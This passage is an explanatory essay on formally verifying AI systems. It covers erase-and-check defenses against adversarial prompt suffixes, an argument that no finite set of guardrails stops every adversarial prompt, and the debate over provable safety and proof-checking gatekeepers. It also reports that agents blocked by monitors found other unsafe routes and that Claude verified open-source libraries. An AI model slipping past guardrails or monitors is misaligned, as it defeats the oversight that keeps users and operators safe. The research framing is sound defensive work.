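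A narrower X contains every sentence made by replacing words with approved substitutes. If ten words each have five options, there are about 9.8 million sentences, and a program that checks 1,000 per second finishes in under three hours. With 30 such words, it would need about 30 billion years. Because a network turns each token into a list of numbers, a verifier can instead draw a box around the numbers for a word and its substitutes, then bound the network's output over that box as it would for an image. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, which can make the bounds loose.

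The SafeNLP problems in the 2026 contest work similarly with whole sentences. α,β-CROWN settled them all, but the networks are tiny, and the proofs don't cover the step that encodes a sentence as numbers. Each proof applies to a box of inputs drawn using a particular set of rewordings, so other rewordings may fall outside it.

Transformers are harder to bound. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems on the contest's image transformers unsolved, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger than the largest of those transformers. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs are also about tiny transformers.

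Some guarantees about edited text don't depend on the model's size. One method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The filter can be of any kind, as long as it always gives the same answer for the same prompt. A program runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1, 2, …, k tokens removed, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a prompt p, an attacker can't get p accepted by adding up to k tokens at the end, because one of the versions the program checks is p itself. Here X is the set of all such extensions of p, and Y contains only a refusal.

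This proof takes k + 1 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert ten tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the program has to consider more than 40 trillion ways to remove them. The method also gives harmless prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm, and it guarantees nothing about a harmful prompt that the filter misses even without the inserted tokens.

For a model that writes text, the required property of the output is usually harder to define than the set of allowed inputs. Some requirements are exact, such as that the reply must be a valid date. A program can enforce this by blocking every token that would break the format, and a proof about that program then covers any model connected to it. "The reply gives no useful help with building a weapon" has no exact definition. If a second model judges the replies, a proof can at best show that they get a good score from that judge,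 and the judge may be wrong.

### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are constraints that developers add to stop a model from producing prohibited content. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment: A Sisyphean Endeavor?* It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true statements unproved. Adding those statements as axioms still leaves others unproved. Vassilev argues that guardrails have the same weakness, so some prompt will get past them however many a developer adds.

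For computer programs, arguments of this kind usually rely on self-reference. Suppose a checker labels every program safe or unsafe. We can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then does something harmful if the answer is "safe" and nothing harmful if the answer is "unsafe". Either label is therefore wrong. A prompt could make a guardrail fail in the same way if the model can carry out the guardrail's calculation.

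The checker can avoid this limit by allowing the second kind of mistake, as a sound but incomplete verifier does when it leaves true properties unproved. A system that refuses every request has a finite guardrail that no prompt can defeat, and so does one that can return only ten approved answers. A theorem about the limits of guardrails therefore has to assume that the system does useful work and can produce outputs outside a safe list.

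The argument also doesn't rule out proofs over a bounded set of inputs. The erase-and-check guarantee, for instance, holds for every permitted extension of a flagged prompt. If prompts have at most 100 tokens and the model is deterministic, a finite table could in principle record which prompts to refuse. The self-referring prompt causes a contradiction only if it is short enough to be in the set and the model can finish the guardrail's calculation.

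The table would be impossibly large, and someone would have to decide which of its entries were harmful. Vassilev also stresses this second difficulty, because human language offers practically limitless ways to hide harmful intent. That is a good reason to doubt any fixed set of rules for open-ended text, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. The difficulty comes from lacking a specification of what counts as harmful, which would be just as much of a problem for a short list of prompts.

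The proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a successful prompt. Vassilev recommends continual searches for new attacks, regular updates and plans for quick recovery, to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof about the taxiing aircraft has the same structure, with equations of motion as the world model and the edges of the runway as the specification. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the related argument that powerful AI will exploit any weakness that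 nobody has proved absent.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, disputes this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but considers a network of even a few billion parameters far too large to verify. Omohundro largely agrees about transformers, and would leave the model unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The model must prove that each proposed action meets a specification, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

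Hu and colleagues certify image networks with up to two billion parameters, but they designed those networks to be certified, and the certificates establish only that a label stays the same under tiny changes to the image. These results don't suggest a way to prove that an ordinary language model gives safe advice.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. One of his examples is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that their products are safe for people. He thinks such verification would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to the complete symbolic rules needed to derive such proofs.

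Omohundro replied that engineers already use simplified models to design safe systems, and that people can choose designs that are easy to verify. For DNA, he proposed a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. One could then prove that a machine never makes a sequence outside the list. Such a proof would be precise and useful, but much weaker than a proof that the products are harmless, because the board still has to judge each sequence using whatever biology is known.

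Such a list is harder to write for an agent that uses the internet. A series of ordinary database requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to include that server's code and the code of everything else the agent could reach.

The two also disagree about whether AI that only answers questions would remove the need for other safety work. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a short program loop turns such a tool into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro accepts this, and wants verified hardware and other infrastructure to limit what agents can do.

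Experiments with simpler gatekeepers for language-model agents have had mixed results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with formal guarantees for an agent's whole task. Requirements on an agent's actions can at least be exact, such as "the agent logs in before it reads any data". But on one benchmark, language models kept the right meaning only 25 to 34 per cent of the time when they translated requirements into a formal planning language. In another study, monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, with one or two narrow studies supporting each claim.

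### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and for ordinary software this is now happening. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that even an unreliable model can write proofs, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid one and the model tries again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years, as with the well-known proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code.

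OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

These libraries already had something close to a specification because all of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Each test passes an arbitrary file to a library. Such a test converts easily into a specification in which X is the set of all files under 64 MB and Y requires the program to exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that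 239 tests were covered.

The number of files in X has more than 150 million digits, so a large input set doesn't by itself prevent a proof. Programmers write code in loops and functions that treat many inputs alike, and a proof can follow the same structure. Training doesn't deliberately give a network this kind of structure. Unless NP = coNP, a proof about a network may also have to be extremely long in the worst case.

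Even a better proof writer can't prove a property that nobody has defined. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and when Claude verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, a published standard defined the correct output. No comparable document defines a helpful answer or a picture of a cat. Proving that a language model never crashes would not rule out dangerous advice.

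AI can draft specifications too, but a proof checker can't verify that those specifications state what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that had to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem was true only because it applied to nothing. Similarly, any claim about a network's behavior on an input region is true if that region is empty. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 per cent of the time.

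Even a good specification depends on assumptions about the machine. Anthropic's proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most desktop computers and servers run x86 code, which uses a different instruction set that is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process.

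Proofs at this level could also cover a small classifier's rounding errors, because compiled code running on a single processor core does the additions in a fixed order. The proofs would still depend on everything beneath that code working correctly. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran random inputs through a version of zlib verified in Lean and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program ran.
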